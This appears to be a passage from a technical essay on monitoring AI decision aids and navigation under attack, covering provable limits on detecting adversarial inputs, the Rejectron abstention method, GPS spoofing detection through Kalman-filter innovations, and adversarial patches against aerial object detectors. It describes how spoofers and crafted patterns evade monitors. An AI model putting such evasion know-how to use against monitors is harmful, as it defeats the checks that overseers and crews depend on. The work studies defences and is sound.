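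The comparison fails for generative tasks, such as writing a summary, where many answers can be right. Two summaries of the same report can differ and both be good. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to an input at level *k* is another input at level *k* + √*k* or above. A model trained on *K* examples can answer inputs up to about level *K*. The attacker starts with an easy input and keeps feeding the model its own answers until it fails, after roughly √*K* rounds. The attacker then encrypts the input the model failed on. Half of the honest inputs are encrypted too, so a detector cannot tell this hard input from an easy one. A mitigator does not need to tell them apart, because it can draw about √*K* new examples that the attacker has never seen,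 which make it just strong enough to answer.

The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist:

- identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data
- publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true
- strongly unforgeable digital signatures.

The result also assumes that the trainer is honest and that all parties have limited computing time. The mitigation half further requires the attacker to have far fewer examples than the trainer. Most cryptographers would find these assumptions reasonable, but the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that summarising intelligence reports resembles it. The result still rules out the general argument that a system that can answer well under attack must be able to detect the attack.

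Encryption also shows that the total variation bound can overstate what a monitor can detect. Encrypted hard inputs and encrypted easy ones may be far apart statistically, and someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them and see the difference. A monitor with realistic computing power cannot, so its detection rate stays close to its false-alarm rate. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch et al.) uses encryption to build attacks that look like natural data and fool every efficient defender. It also shows that a defence always exists for a large family of simpler tasks.

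### Abstaining where the training data leave room for doubt

Goldwasser and colleagues gave a defence for that family in 2020. Unlike an ordinary classifier, their system may abstain, and it waits for a batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding which ones to answer. This keeps its errors low even if an adversary who knows the model, the training data and the algorithm has chosen every input in the batch.

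Suppose a vehicle counts as a launcher if its length lies between two limits, which the system has to learn. In the training data all the launchers are 11 to 13 metres long, and all other vehicles are shorter than 9 or longer than 16. The trained classifier happens to put its limits at 10 and 14.5 metres. The enemy then sends 100 vehicles, including 30 trucks that are 14 metres long, and the classifier calls all 30 launchers. The algorithm, Rejectron, proceeds as follows:

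1. It searches for another rule of the same type that fits the training data perfectly but disagrees with the classifier on more than a set share of the batch, here 10%. A rule with limits of 10 and 13.5 metres qualifies, because it disagrees on the 30 trucks.
2. It abstains wherever the two rules disagree, which means on every vehicle between 13.5 and 14.5 metres.
3. It repeats the search on the remaining vehicles and stops when no rule disagrees with the classifier on more than 10% of the batch.

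Each round removes more than 10% of the batch, so there can be at most ten rounds. A single 14-metre truck would have caused no abstention, but the cluster of them reveals the enemy.

Errors stay low because the search includes the true rule, which fits the training data perfectly. If the classifier were still wrong on more than 10% of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Abstentions on honest inputs stay low because every rule the search selects agrees with the classifier on all the training data. No training input falls in a rejected region, so few new honest inputs should either.

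How few depends on the variety of rules in the search. Statisticians measure this by the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For length limits *d* is 2. Any two vehicles can receive any combination of labels, but among three, no pair of limits can include the shortest and the longest while leaving out the middle one. With *n* training inputs, *n* inputs in the batch and a probability *δ* of failure, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the share of errors in the batch and the share of honest inputs rejected are both at most

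*ε* = √((2*d*/*n*) log₂ 2*n*) + (1/*n*) log₂(1/*δ*).

Apart from logarithms, this limit shrinks as √(*d*/*n*). For *d* = 10, *n* = 10,000 and *δ* = 1%, it is 17%. With a million inputs of each sort, it is 2%. Without an adversary, errors shrink much faster, as *d*/*n*. For *d* = 10 and *n* = 10,000, *d*/*n* is 0.1%, while √(*d*/*n*) is 3.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some types of rule, no algorithm can improve on √(*d*/*n*) when it must limit errors and honest rejections separately. A builder can lower one limit by accepting a much higher limit on the other. With 10,000 inputs, lowering the limit on errors to 5% raises the limit on honest rejections to 57%. These are worst-case figures, and real performance may be much better. For a modern neural network, whose VC dimension grows with its millions of weights, the formula gives no useful limit.

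The share of the batch that the system rejects is at most the share of honest inputs it would reject plus the share the adversary altered. This is the bound from the start of the section, which limited what a monitor can catch, applied to abstentions instead of alarms. It now limits how many answers an attack can prevent. If the system would reject 17% of honest inputs and the adversary alters 30% of the batch, it rejects at most 47% of the batch.

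Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. To play the adversary, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel very slightly in each. They combined these 24,000 copies with 24,000 ordinary letters to form a test batch. Their program learned to distinguish the training images from the test batch and rejected whatever clearly belonged to the test batch. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it accepted. It also did well on a second batch, in which capital letters replaced the copies.

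For comparison they ran SelectiveNet, then a leading program for abstaining, which judges each image by itself. Its error rate was 0.8% on the batch with capitals and 77% on the batch with copies. The 77% presumably covers only the copies, because the other half of that batch was ordinary letters. The test shows the value of looking at a whole batch, but the attack was easy to spot. An enemy who used thousands of different errors, instead of thousands of copies of the same eight, would leave a less obvious cluster.

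### Forced abstention and perfect decoys

The guarantee limits wrong answers, but the adversary can still force the system to give no answer. If he alters every input, the system may have to reject the entire batch, which might serve his purpose if he wants his launchers to survive.

How much forced abstention matters depends on the harm each abstention does. Kalai and Kanade assign a fixed loss to each abstention and choose the abstentions that minimise the worst total loss under any rule consistent with the training data. Their average loss per input is at most the loss from one abstention times the share of altered inputs, plus a term that shrinks as *d*/*n*. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention, which sends the image to an analyst, counts as 0.1. If the enemy alters 30% of 10,000 inputs and *d* is 10, the average loss is at most 0.03 + 0.029, or about 0.06 per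 input. They avoid the slower √(*d*/*n*) rate because they limit the combined loss instead of limiting errors and rejections of unaltered inputs separately. But the loss from an abstention is unlikely to stay fixed in a war, because analysts can review the first hundred images in a few hours, while the next ten thousand may have to wait.

Both guarantees also require the true label to depend on the input in a fixed way. In the example, a 14-metre vehicle was always a truck, both in training and in the enemy's batch. A perfect decoy breaks this requirement because the same image can show either a launcher or plywood. The proof that errors stay low assumes that the true rule is among those the algorithm searches, but here no rule can label every image correctly. The algorithm could label every such image "launcher" without abstaining and be wrong about every decoy.

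Partial violations also weaken what a monitor can guarantee. If the best available rule is wrong on 5% of inputs both in training and in use, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections of legitimate inputs will both stay below about 8%. A second measurement can restore the missing rule if it separates launchers from decoys, but more images of the same kind cannot. For example, if launchers are warm and plywood decoys are cold, the image and temperature together again determine the label. This no longer holds once the enemy starts heating the decoys.

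### Rejecting an input, a batch or part of a stream

In each round, Rejectron must find the rule that makes the fewest errors on a set of data, which can take too long to be practical even for simple types of rule. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithms for several types, including rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary. The algorithms assume that the training data follow a known, well-behaved pattern such as the bell curve. They repeatedly remove regions made up almost entirely of outliers, and the share of inputs they reject is at most the total variation distance plus a small allowance.

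A cruder approach, testable learning, either accepts the whole batch and guarantees few errors, or rejects all of it. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes the original testers as fragile, because they may reject data that deviate only slightly from the expected pattern. Drone video varies from day to day, so a tester like that could put an aid out of action even if the enemy did nothing. Goel and colleagues built testers that accept moderate shifts.

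Klivans and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the training data, rejecting whole batches is no easier than picking out individual inputs. A tester that rejects a batch has told it apart from the training data, so some test on single inputs must do slightly better than chance. Their method builds on that slight advantage by dividing the inputs into regions until, in each region, either the tester accepts or nearly all the points come from one source. It then abstains in the regions that contain almost only new data. Because the two problems are equivalent, known evidence that picking out individual inputs is computationally intractable, even for flat boundaries, also applies to rejecting batches. Klivans and colleagues also showed that a learner can learn flat boundaries efficiently if, before the batch arrives, it can ask for the true labels of inputs it chooses. A builder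 with a test range can do something similar by photographing known vehicles of his choice.

Neither approach suits an aid that must answer each input as it comes. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, study a stream of *T* inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of his own. Every wrong answer and every abstention on an honest input counts against the learner, but abstentions on inserted inputs do not. If the learner knows how honest inputs are distributed, it can keep its mistakes to about *d* log *T*. For a million inputs and *d* = 10, that means at most about 480 mistakes and, on average, no more than two abstentions on honest inputs.

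The guarantees are weaker when the monitor does not know the distribution of honest inputs. Against an adversary who fixes his insertions in advance, the best balance is of order √(*dT*) for both mistakes and abstentions on honest inputs, or around 3,000 of each in the same stream if constants are ignored. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. If the adversary adapts as he goes, their guarantees cover only certain types of rule. For flat boundaries in *p* dimensions, the guarantees include a factor of *p*⁵, which is 100,000 for ten measurements.

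Most of these results hold even if the learner never sees the true label of an input it abstained on, as with a commander who holds fire and never finds out what was under a camouflage net. But the true labels must follow a fixed rule, and the learner must see the true label whenever it answers.

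## Checking satellite navigation against independent sensors

A decoy can look exactly like a launcher, but a false satellite position also has to be consistent with how an aircraft moves. A jump of two kilometres in one second, for example, is physically impossible. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the aircraft's motion without any outside signal, so they provide an independent check on satellite positions. Nearly all modern aircraft already carry these inertial sensors, and engineers have used them to derive more exact guarantees than exist for images or text.

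Jamming drowns a satellite signal in noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one that looks genuine. Crews notice jamming because the receiver usually stops reporting a position, but a spoofed receiver keeps working normally. The format of civil GPS signals is public, and the signals carry no proof of origin. A skilled spoofer starts by matching the genuine signals, then shifts the receiver's reported position gradually so that it never jumps.

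### How a filter combines the two sources

Inertial sensors are precise over a few seconds, but their small errors add up, so the position estimate drifts. Satellite positions are noisier from one moment to the next but do not drift. Most navigation systems combine the two in a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the inertial data and then corrects the prediction with the satellite data.

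Suppose the filter uses the other sensors to predict that an aircraft is 1,000 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the satellite receiver measures 1,010 metres, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The difference between the measurement and the prediction, here 10 metres, is called the innovation. If neither source has been tampered with, their errors are independent, so the innovation has a variance of 3² + 4² = 25 and a standard deviation of 5 metres. A 10-metre innovation is therefore two standard deviations, which is unusual but no cause for alarm.

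The filter then moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the satellite position. This fraction, called the gain, is the prediction's share of the total variance, 9/25 = 0.36, so the new estimate is 1,003.6 metres. Its standard deviation is 2.4 metres and grows back to 3 metres by the next reading because the inertial sensors drift.

This correction also lets a spoofer shift the estimate, because each false reading pulls it towards the false position and the next prediction starts from there. An extra sensor does not necessarily prevent this. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test in which false GPS signals sent from 620 metres away made a hovering drone seem to be rising, so its autopilot flew it downwards. The drone had an altimeter and its filter ignored GPS height, but the false signals still worked because the filter used GPS vertical velocity to predict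 the next height.

Airliners have had similar trouble. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024), a technical guide, describes about 20 early reports from spoofed aircraft, which included uncertain positions, wrong clocks and apparent failures of the inertial system. Some crews could no longer navigate on their own and needed directions from air traffic control. A likely explanation is that the inertial systems had accepted corrections from the false GPS signals and were therefore no longer independent of GPS.

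### Adding up a hundred innovations

A subtle spoofer keeps every innovation small, so a monitor has to add many of them up. The standard test divides each innovation *γ* by its expected standard deviation, squares the result and sums over *n* readings:

*q* = Σ *γ*²/*S*,

where *S* is the expected variance, 25 in the example. When a reading covers several satellites at once, *γ* is a list of numbers and *S* a matrix, and each term becomes *γ*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*γ*. This has the same form as the out-of-distribution score for images, except that the comparison is with another sensor's prediction instead of a cloud of training data.

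With authentic signals, each term averages 1, so 100 readings total about 100. The total follows a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom and exceeds 135.8 only 1% of the time. A builder who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% therefore sets the threshold at 135.8.

Suppose a spoofer adds a steady bias of 1 metre to every innovation. The bias is a fifth of a standard deviation, and its square adds an average of 0.04 per reading, so over 100 readings the average total rises from 100 to 104. Since the total normally varies by about 14 either way, the monitor raises an alarm only about 2% of the time.

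Adding the innovations without squaring them works much better here. The bias adds up to 100 metres, while the noise partly cancels, so its sum has a standard deviation of only √100 × 5 = 50 metres. On average, the total is two standard deviations above zero. A one-sided test with a 1% false alarm rate has its threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, which the total exceeds about 37% of the time. If the builder does not know which way the spoofer will pull and must test for both directions, the detection rate falls to 28%.

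Against other manipulations the signed sum can do far worse than the squared test:

| What the spoofer adds to each innovation | Alarm from squared test | Alarm from one-sided signed sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% |
| A steady 1 m in the expected direction | 2% | 37% |
| A steady 3 m in the expected direction | 49% | over 99.9% |
| A steady 1 m in the opposite direction | 2% | almost 0% |
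| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 m | 99% | 5% |

Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, chose the squared test because, they argue, the more a defender assumes about the attack, the more vulnerable he is to an attacker who does something else. They looked for a pair of strategies, one for each side, that neither side could improve on by changing only its own, but did not find one.

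The calculations assume that the noise is independent from reading to reading and follows a bell curve, and that the builder knows its exact size. They also assume that the attack is present in all 100 readings and that the monitor tests the total only once. Real satellite noise includes more large errors than a bell curve predicts, especially where signals bounce off buildings, so a real threshold would have to be higher.

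The bias in the innovations is also much smaller than the position error it causes. In the example, the filter corrects its estimate by 36% of each innovation, so a steady 1-metre bias moves the estimate by 36 centimetres at every reading. The spoofer keeps the bias at 1 metre by moving the false position another 36 centimetres each time. After 100 readings, the estimated position is 36 metres wrong, and the squared test has had a 2% chance of detecting the spoofing.

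### Why navigators use integrity risk

Whether those 36 metres matter depends on what the aircraft is doing. Navigation engineers therefore set an alert limit, the largest error that is still safe. Integrity risk is the probability that an error exceeds this limit with no alarm raised, as Nam, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Filter Innovation-Based Optimal Integrity Monitoring Against Unknown Bias in Time Updates*, define it:

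integrity risk = Pr(|error| > alert limit and no alarm).

With an alert limit of 30 metres, the example attack has a 99.4% chance of pushing the error past the limit and a 98% chance of raising no alarm in the squared test. Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017), in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, proved that the filter's current error is statistically independent of its innovations, so the two probabilities can be multiplied to give an integrity risk of 97%. With the signed sum instead of the squared test, the risk is 62%.

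With an alert limit of 50 metres, the same attack has an integrity risk of about three in a billion, because the error hardly ever gets that large. The detection rate is 2% in both cases, so using it alone would make the monitor look useless even where the attack is harmless. It would also count an alarm as a fully successful detection even if the aircraft had already left its safe corridor.

Safety engineers often multiply integrity risk by the probability that a fault occurs. That is reasonable for a component with a known failure record, but nobody has a comparable record for an enemy. Bhatti and Humphreys set the probability of an attack to 1, so their figures apply once somebody has decided to attack.

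### Steering a yacht off course

In June 2013 Bhatti and Humphreys took a spoofer aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's cooperation. Their false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second. The captain steered to correct the drift, which took the yacht off its real course while the screen showed it staying within its corridor. When the yacht was 200 metres off course, the researchers raised the false drift to 2 metres per second.

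They later ran the recorded data through a monitor based on dead reckoning, which predicts a ship's position from its compass heading and its speed through the water. All large ships can do this, but currents also move a ship. From the bridge, the drift caused by a current of 0.5 metres per second (about one knot) looks just like the spoofed drift.

Bhatti and Humphreys allowed the monitor one false alarm a month and calculated how often it should compare GPS with dead reckoning. If the checks are too frequent, no single gap between the two stands out, but if they are too far apart, the attack is over before the next one. The best interval for an alert limit of 200 metres was about 250 seconds. A ship drifting at 0.5 metres per second moves 200 metres in under seven minutes, which leaves time for one or two checks. For the worst attack considered, the calculated integrity risk was 0.90, averaged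 over all possible starting times.

The trial agreed with the calculation. The monitor did not detect the slow drift before the yacht was 200 metres off course. It detected the fast drift before the yacht was 700 metres off course for four of the five check timings tested. The yacht's speed log was broken, so the predictions were based on an assumed steady speed of 15 knots through the water, which may have made them less accurate.

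The risk is lower for a ship with more room. In a separate calculation, an alert limit of 3 kilometres reduced the integrity risk to 0.67, and limits above 7 kilometres reduced it to nearly zero for any reasonable attack. Dead reckoning can therefore protect a ship in mid-ocean, but it would be little help on a narrow, rocky approach to a harbour. Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any monitor using the same instruments could do better.

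Comparing radar echoes with the charted coastline would help considerably, but the two often match poorly even in normal conditions, so many crews do not try it or do not trust the result. Crews can also overlook plain evidence. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose, the unit switched to dead reckoning, and nobody on the bridge noticed. The crew misidentified one buoy and disregarded the absence of another, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 31 kilometres off course.

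### Gusts, bumps and the spoofer's own errors

Aircraft have much better inertial sensors than ships do, and the constant small movements caused by gusts and autopilot corrections help reveal spoofing. The inertial sensors measure these movements, and genuine satellite signals reflect them. A spoofer has to reproduce them in the false signals, which requires knowing where the aircraft is at every moment.

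Tanıl and colleagues simulated a Boeing 747 on its final approach, with a vertical alert limit of 10 metres and a false-alarm probability of one in a million. Their spoofer knows exactly how accurate the aircraft's sensors are and calculates the sequence of false readings that maximises the integrity risk. The sequence starts with tiny errors, which spoil the filter's calibration of its inertial sensors, and builds up to larger ones. If the spoofer also tracks the aircraft perfectly and without delay, a 140-second attack has an integrity risk of 5.9 in a million, whereas the strictest aviation requirement is one in a billion. Longer attacks carry a higher risk.

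A real tracking device, such as a laser, makes small errors that add noise to the spoofer's false signals. The squared test detects this noise well, as the last row of the table shows. Once the standard deviation of the tracking error exceeded 4 millimetres, the integrity risk stayed below one in a billion for every attack length tested. Tanıl and colleagues consider 4-millimetre accuracy unrealistic with existing lasers, radars and cameras.

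The result is strong, but it comes from a simulation with high-quality inertial sensors. To save computing time, Tanıl and colleagues averaged over only 20 random samples of the tracking error, which is few for a claim about one-in-a-billion events. Their monitor also starts adding up innovations when the attack begins. They found that attacks beginning later were less dangerous, but left earlier ones to future work. They also assume that tracking errors are independent from one reading to the next, but a spoofer who smooths his tracking data can stay hidden for longer.

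Bumps and potholes jolt a road vehicle unpredictably, as gusts do an aircraft. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*, by Clements, Yoder and Humphreys, tests a monitor on recordings from a vehicle fitted with many sensors in Austin, Texas. The monitor measures the phase of the satellite's radio wave, which reveals movements of a few millimetres, and compares it with what the inertial sensors measured over the previous two seconds.

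Broadcasting false signals in the city would have been illegal, so they altered the recordings instead. They gave the satellite measurements slightly wrong times, which made the vehicle's satellite position lag behind its real movement. The subtlest attack, a shift of 0.05 seconds, produced an error of only half a metre after ten seconds. This is a severe test because the altered measurements contain no trace of the genuine signals, which a real spoofer would struggle to cancel.

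The alarm threshold was the highest score in the unaltered recordings. In streets with low buildings, the monitor caught all three attacks tested within one second using an industrial-grade inertial sensor, and within two seconds using a cheap consumer one. Among tall buildings, reflected signals raise the scores of unaltered data, so the threshold has to be higher. At that higher threshold, the industrial sensor would have missed the subtlest attack, and the consumer sensor would have caught only the crudest. There were no false alarms, but only because the threshold came from the same recordings. The method also needs a reference receiver nearby and a type of filter that passenger cars did not yet have in 2022.

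### How wrong could the position be now?

Aviation systems calculate a protection level to show how wrong the current position might be, since an integrity risk calculated in advance does not show this. There should be only a very small, stated probability that the error exceeds this distance without an alarm. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the crew should not rely on the position for the approach.

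One way to bound the position error is to keep a second estimate that uses only the inertial sensors after some earlier moment. Suppose this inertial estimate has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the ordinary filter's estimate has one of 6 metres. The two share some of their errors, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(10² − 6²) = 8 metres. For a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000, the monitor raises an alarm if the gap exceeds 4.4 standard deviations, or 35 metres. The inertial estimate is within 4.9 standard deviations, or 49 metres, of the truth in all but one case in a million. If there is no alarm, the ordinary estimate should therefore be within 35 + 49 = 84 metres of the truth, whatever the spoofer is doing.

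This assumes that coasting began before the spoofing did. Because the spoofing's start time is unknown, the system keeps several coasting estimates with staggered starting times, and one that began early enough can take over after an alarm. The check is best at catching fast attacks, because the protection level grows as the coasting estimates drift. Slow attacks take time to show, so summed innovations are better at catching them. A system can run both checks if it divides its allowed false alarms between them. The main drawback is the extra computing, since, as Nam and colleagues note, methods that compare separate estimates need an extra filter for each fault they guard against.

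A second antenna can also help detect spoofing. Genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all of its signals from one place, and two antennas can pick up the difference. Blanch, Lo and colleagues (2025) use this method to calculate protection levels in *Protection Levels Against Spoofing Using Dual Antennas*. The paper builds on their earlier work, which evaluated the method on measurements from actual spoofing events.

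### Signals that prove where they came from

A receiver could also check whether a signal is genuine. The US military's GPS signals use encrypted codes that look random to anyone without the secret key, so an enemy cannot generate them in advance. Europe's Galileo system offers civilians a weaker check. Its satellites add short cryptographic tags to the data they broadcast and reveal the key for each tag only afterwards, when it is too late for a forger to use it. The tags show that the data about satellite orbits and clocks are genuine, but not that the signal came straight from the satellite.

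Neither scheme stops an enemy from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them at higher power. Psiaki and Humphreys explain in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* that this could work even against encrypted military signals, because the enemy can repeat a signal without understanding it. If the enemy uses the simplest equipment, the victim's receiver reports the position of the enemy's recording antenna. An enemy with several antennas could delay each satellite's signal separately and produce other false positions.

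Replayed signals always arrive late. A delay of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres of travel at the speed of light. A receiver with its own accurate clock can detect when satellite time suddenly falls behind, although a very short delay may be hard to distinguish from the clock's own error.

Authentication also makes Iran's best-known spoofing claim doubtful. Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's communications and then fed it false GPS coordinates, so that it landed in Iran believing it was near its base in Afghanistan. Shepard and colleagues call the claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, though they mention a conjecture that Iran jammed those signals and the drone fell back on civil GPS. Psiaki and Humphreys also report the story only as the engineer's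 claim. The capture is therefore weak evidence that anyone has spoofed a military receiver. The conjecture still points to a real danger, because a receiver that switches to unprotected signals when jammed loses the benefit of the protected ones.

Most civilian vehicles could not use authenticated signals. According to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), many ships receive only the original civil GPS signal, and no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use any other.

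### Noticing a false position in the Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran exposed such receivers to spoofing on a large scale. In the first 24 hours, interference affected more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf, according to *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* by Windward, a maritime intelligence company. Windward calls the interference jamming, but many receivers were reporting false positions, which is the effect of spoofing. Ships appeared to be at airports and at a nuclear power plant, and one large oil tanker waiting off Qatar appeared in six different areas within a day. Windward later reported that the number of affected ships had passed 1,650 by 7 March. In November the interference was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, according to Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, and shipping companies were retraining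 crews in traditional navigation.

These crews could detect the problem without a chi-square test. Todd Humphreys, who helped run the yacht trial, told Scientific American that experienced crews know their equipment is compromised once it shows them circling on land. But an alarm or a glance at the screen shows only that the displayed position is wrong. To find their true position, crews have to take bearings on the shore or use radar that does not depend on GPS. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* adds that a tablet with a better GPS chip might help, but insurers might refuse to pay after a collision if the crew had relied on unapproved equipment.

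Ships also transmit their false positions to one another. Large vessels carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position and speed by radio so that others can avoid them. AIS takes the position from the ship's own satellite receiver, so a captain who has worked out where he is may still be broadcasting a false position, and his screen shows hundreds of other ships in the wrong places. Humphreys regards this as the greater danger in a strait that is 21 miles wide at its narrowest and carries ships that need kilometres to stop.

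The same broadcasts feed tracking websites, insurers' compliance software and military decision aids such as Palantir's MetaConstellation. According to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*, automated compliance systems can treat a false track as evidence that a ship has called at a port or entered a country's waters. Remote users of these systems have no access to the ship's inertial sensors or its view of the shore.

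Comparing a ship's GPS track with the heading it broadcasts at the same time can expose some false tracks. The heading usually comes from the ship's compass, so GPS spoofing leaves it largely intact. On 10 March, ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait. Schuler (2026) reports in *Electronic Fog of War* that the tracking company MarineTraffic used this comparison to expose the tracks as false. The analytics firm Kpler also began filtering out false crossings of the strait.

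Filtering cannot restore ships that are missing from the data. In March the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant shipping, warned that counts based on AIS may leave out ships that have switched it off or suffered interference. JMIC had recorded more than 600 disruptions in the previous 24 hours (JMIC, 2026). According to its advisory of 12 November 2026, independent tracking data in mid-November showed between a few and about a dozen ships passing through the strait each day, while US naval data showed about 34 with American assistance.

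### Looking for the ship itself

Comparing heading with track works against an outside spoofer, who controls only the satellite signals. It fails when the ship's own crew is lying, because they can falsify everything the ship broadcasts, or when someone on shore invents a ship. In November 2026 a large tanker called *Khat Shekan* appeared on tracking sites, apparently sailing past the US blockade of Iran. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) notes that the ship had no track record, which was a warning sign. According to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), the monitoring group TankerTrackers said within hours that the tanker did not exist, and satellite images showed no ship making the reported movements.

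*Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity*, by SkyTruth, a group that monitors the environment from satellite images, examined the positions broadcast by the tanker *Skipper*, which US forces boarded on 10 December 2025. On 5 July, outside interference had made the ship's reported position jump into circles near an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. A few hours later, its track became unrealistic in a different way. At 02:39 on 6 July, the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 passed over the broadcast position and detected no ship there, although the *Skipper* is 333 metres long and should have shown up clearly. SkyTruth concluded that the operators had very likely falsified the later track themselves.

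The radar image could disprove the reported position, but finding out where the tanker had gone took a second sighting. TankerTrackers told SkyTruth that the ship had appeared at an oil terminal on Iran's Kharg Island on 8 July, while its signal was still showing a false route towards Iraqi waters.

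## Checking imagery for decoys, camouflage and altered objects

The radar satellite exposed the *Skipper*'s false track because the ship's operators controlled its broadcast but not its appearance on radar. On land, an opponent can change the scene itself by parking a dummy launcher in the open, hiding a real one under a net, or attaching a printed pattern that makes an object detector overlook it. An object detector is a model that draws a labelled box around each thing it finds in an image. A monitor can run five kinds of check on such a detector, and an opponent needs something different to get past each one.

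| Check | What it can catch | What the opponent must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution score | Strange patterns, crude dummies | Make the scene look ordinary at the camera's resolution |
| Agreement between models | Patterns made for one model | Find a pattern that fools all of them |
| Consistency over time and angle | Patterns that work only in some frames, flat or motionless dummies | Build in three dimensions and move the dummies |
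| Agreement between visible, thermal and radar images | Cold or non-metallic dummies, simple camouflage | Imitate or hide heat and metal as well as shape |
| Fit with context | Dummies with no tracks, crew or supplies | Provide them, or use a site that real vehicles have left |

A dummy that looks exactly like a launcher will pass any check that uses only the image, as the example of the 100 launcher images showed. But most dummies don't look exactly like the real thing.

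### Scoring how unfamiliar an image looks

Recent tests of out-of-distribution detectors on overhead images are discouraging, even without an adversary. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one public collection of aerial scenes, RESISC45, and tested them on another, UCMerced, which covers different places. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They then ran six detectors on the images, one image at a time. Given one familiar and one shifted image, the best detector scored the shifted one higher 77% of the time and the worst 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

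The detectors had a false-positive rate of 83–88% when set to a true-positive rate of 95%. If shifted images count as positives, the detectors flagged more than four in five ordinary images when set to catch 95% of shifted ones. Some researchers instead count ordinary images as positives, in which case the detectors missed 83–88% of shifted images while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. Either result would make them of little use to an analyst. The classifier also still labelled most of the shifted images correctly, so many of the alarms on shifted images would have concerned correct labels.

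Tests that compare a whole batch of images with the training data did better. One of them, the Cramér–von Mises test, reliably recognised batches of only 16 shifted images, while others needed larger batches. Almansour and Tonguz did not include the time spent collecting a batch in their measurements. A drone that photographs a new site every ten seconds needs nearly three minutes to collect 16 images and almost eleven to collect 64. The batches also contained only shifted images, whereas an opponent's few decoys would be scattered among hundreds of ordinary scenes.

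Changes in the defender's own equipment also make detectors less reliable. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) trained detectors on 94 categories of satellite image and tested whether they could pick out unfamiliar categories. Their performance fell by about 20–30% when the images came from a new angle, height, resolution or time, and by about 30–40% when they came from a different type of sensor. The detectors often flagged familiar categories as unfamiliar. A drone's height and angle differ from flight to flight, so a threshold that suits one flight may produce many false alarms on the next.

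Safety engineers can use these scores to detect when a system has left the conditions it was designed for, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). A dummy launcher in a field is well within those conditions, so the scores may not flag it. Hidden vehicles pose a different problem. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the standard measures for these detectors do not show whether the software overlooked an unknown object altogether. A monitor that scores only the boxes the aid has drawn cannot flag a vehicle if a pattern or net prevents the aid from drawing a box around it.

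### Printed patterns and second opinions

In RAND's 2022 test, printed patterns stopped working once the drone was well above 100 feet. They remain a threat at shorter range, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that patterns placed on vehicles still work against aerial detectors in the physical world.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested several defences for a car detector using 843 images from a camera above a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The attacker puts one pattern on his car's roof to hide the car from the detector. In the easier test, he designs the pattern for the original detector and knows nothing about the defence. In the harder test, he knows the defended model and adapts the pattern to it. The researchers measured the detector's average confidence that a car was present. A detector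 normally reports a car when its confidence exceeds 0.50.

| Pattern on the car | Detector retrained on local images | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Made for the original detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Same attack, printed and photographed | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Adapted to the model under test | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Most damaging adapted version | not reported | 0.48 |

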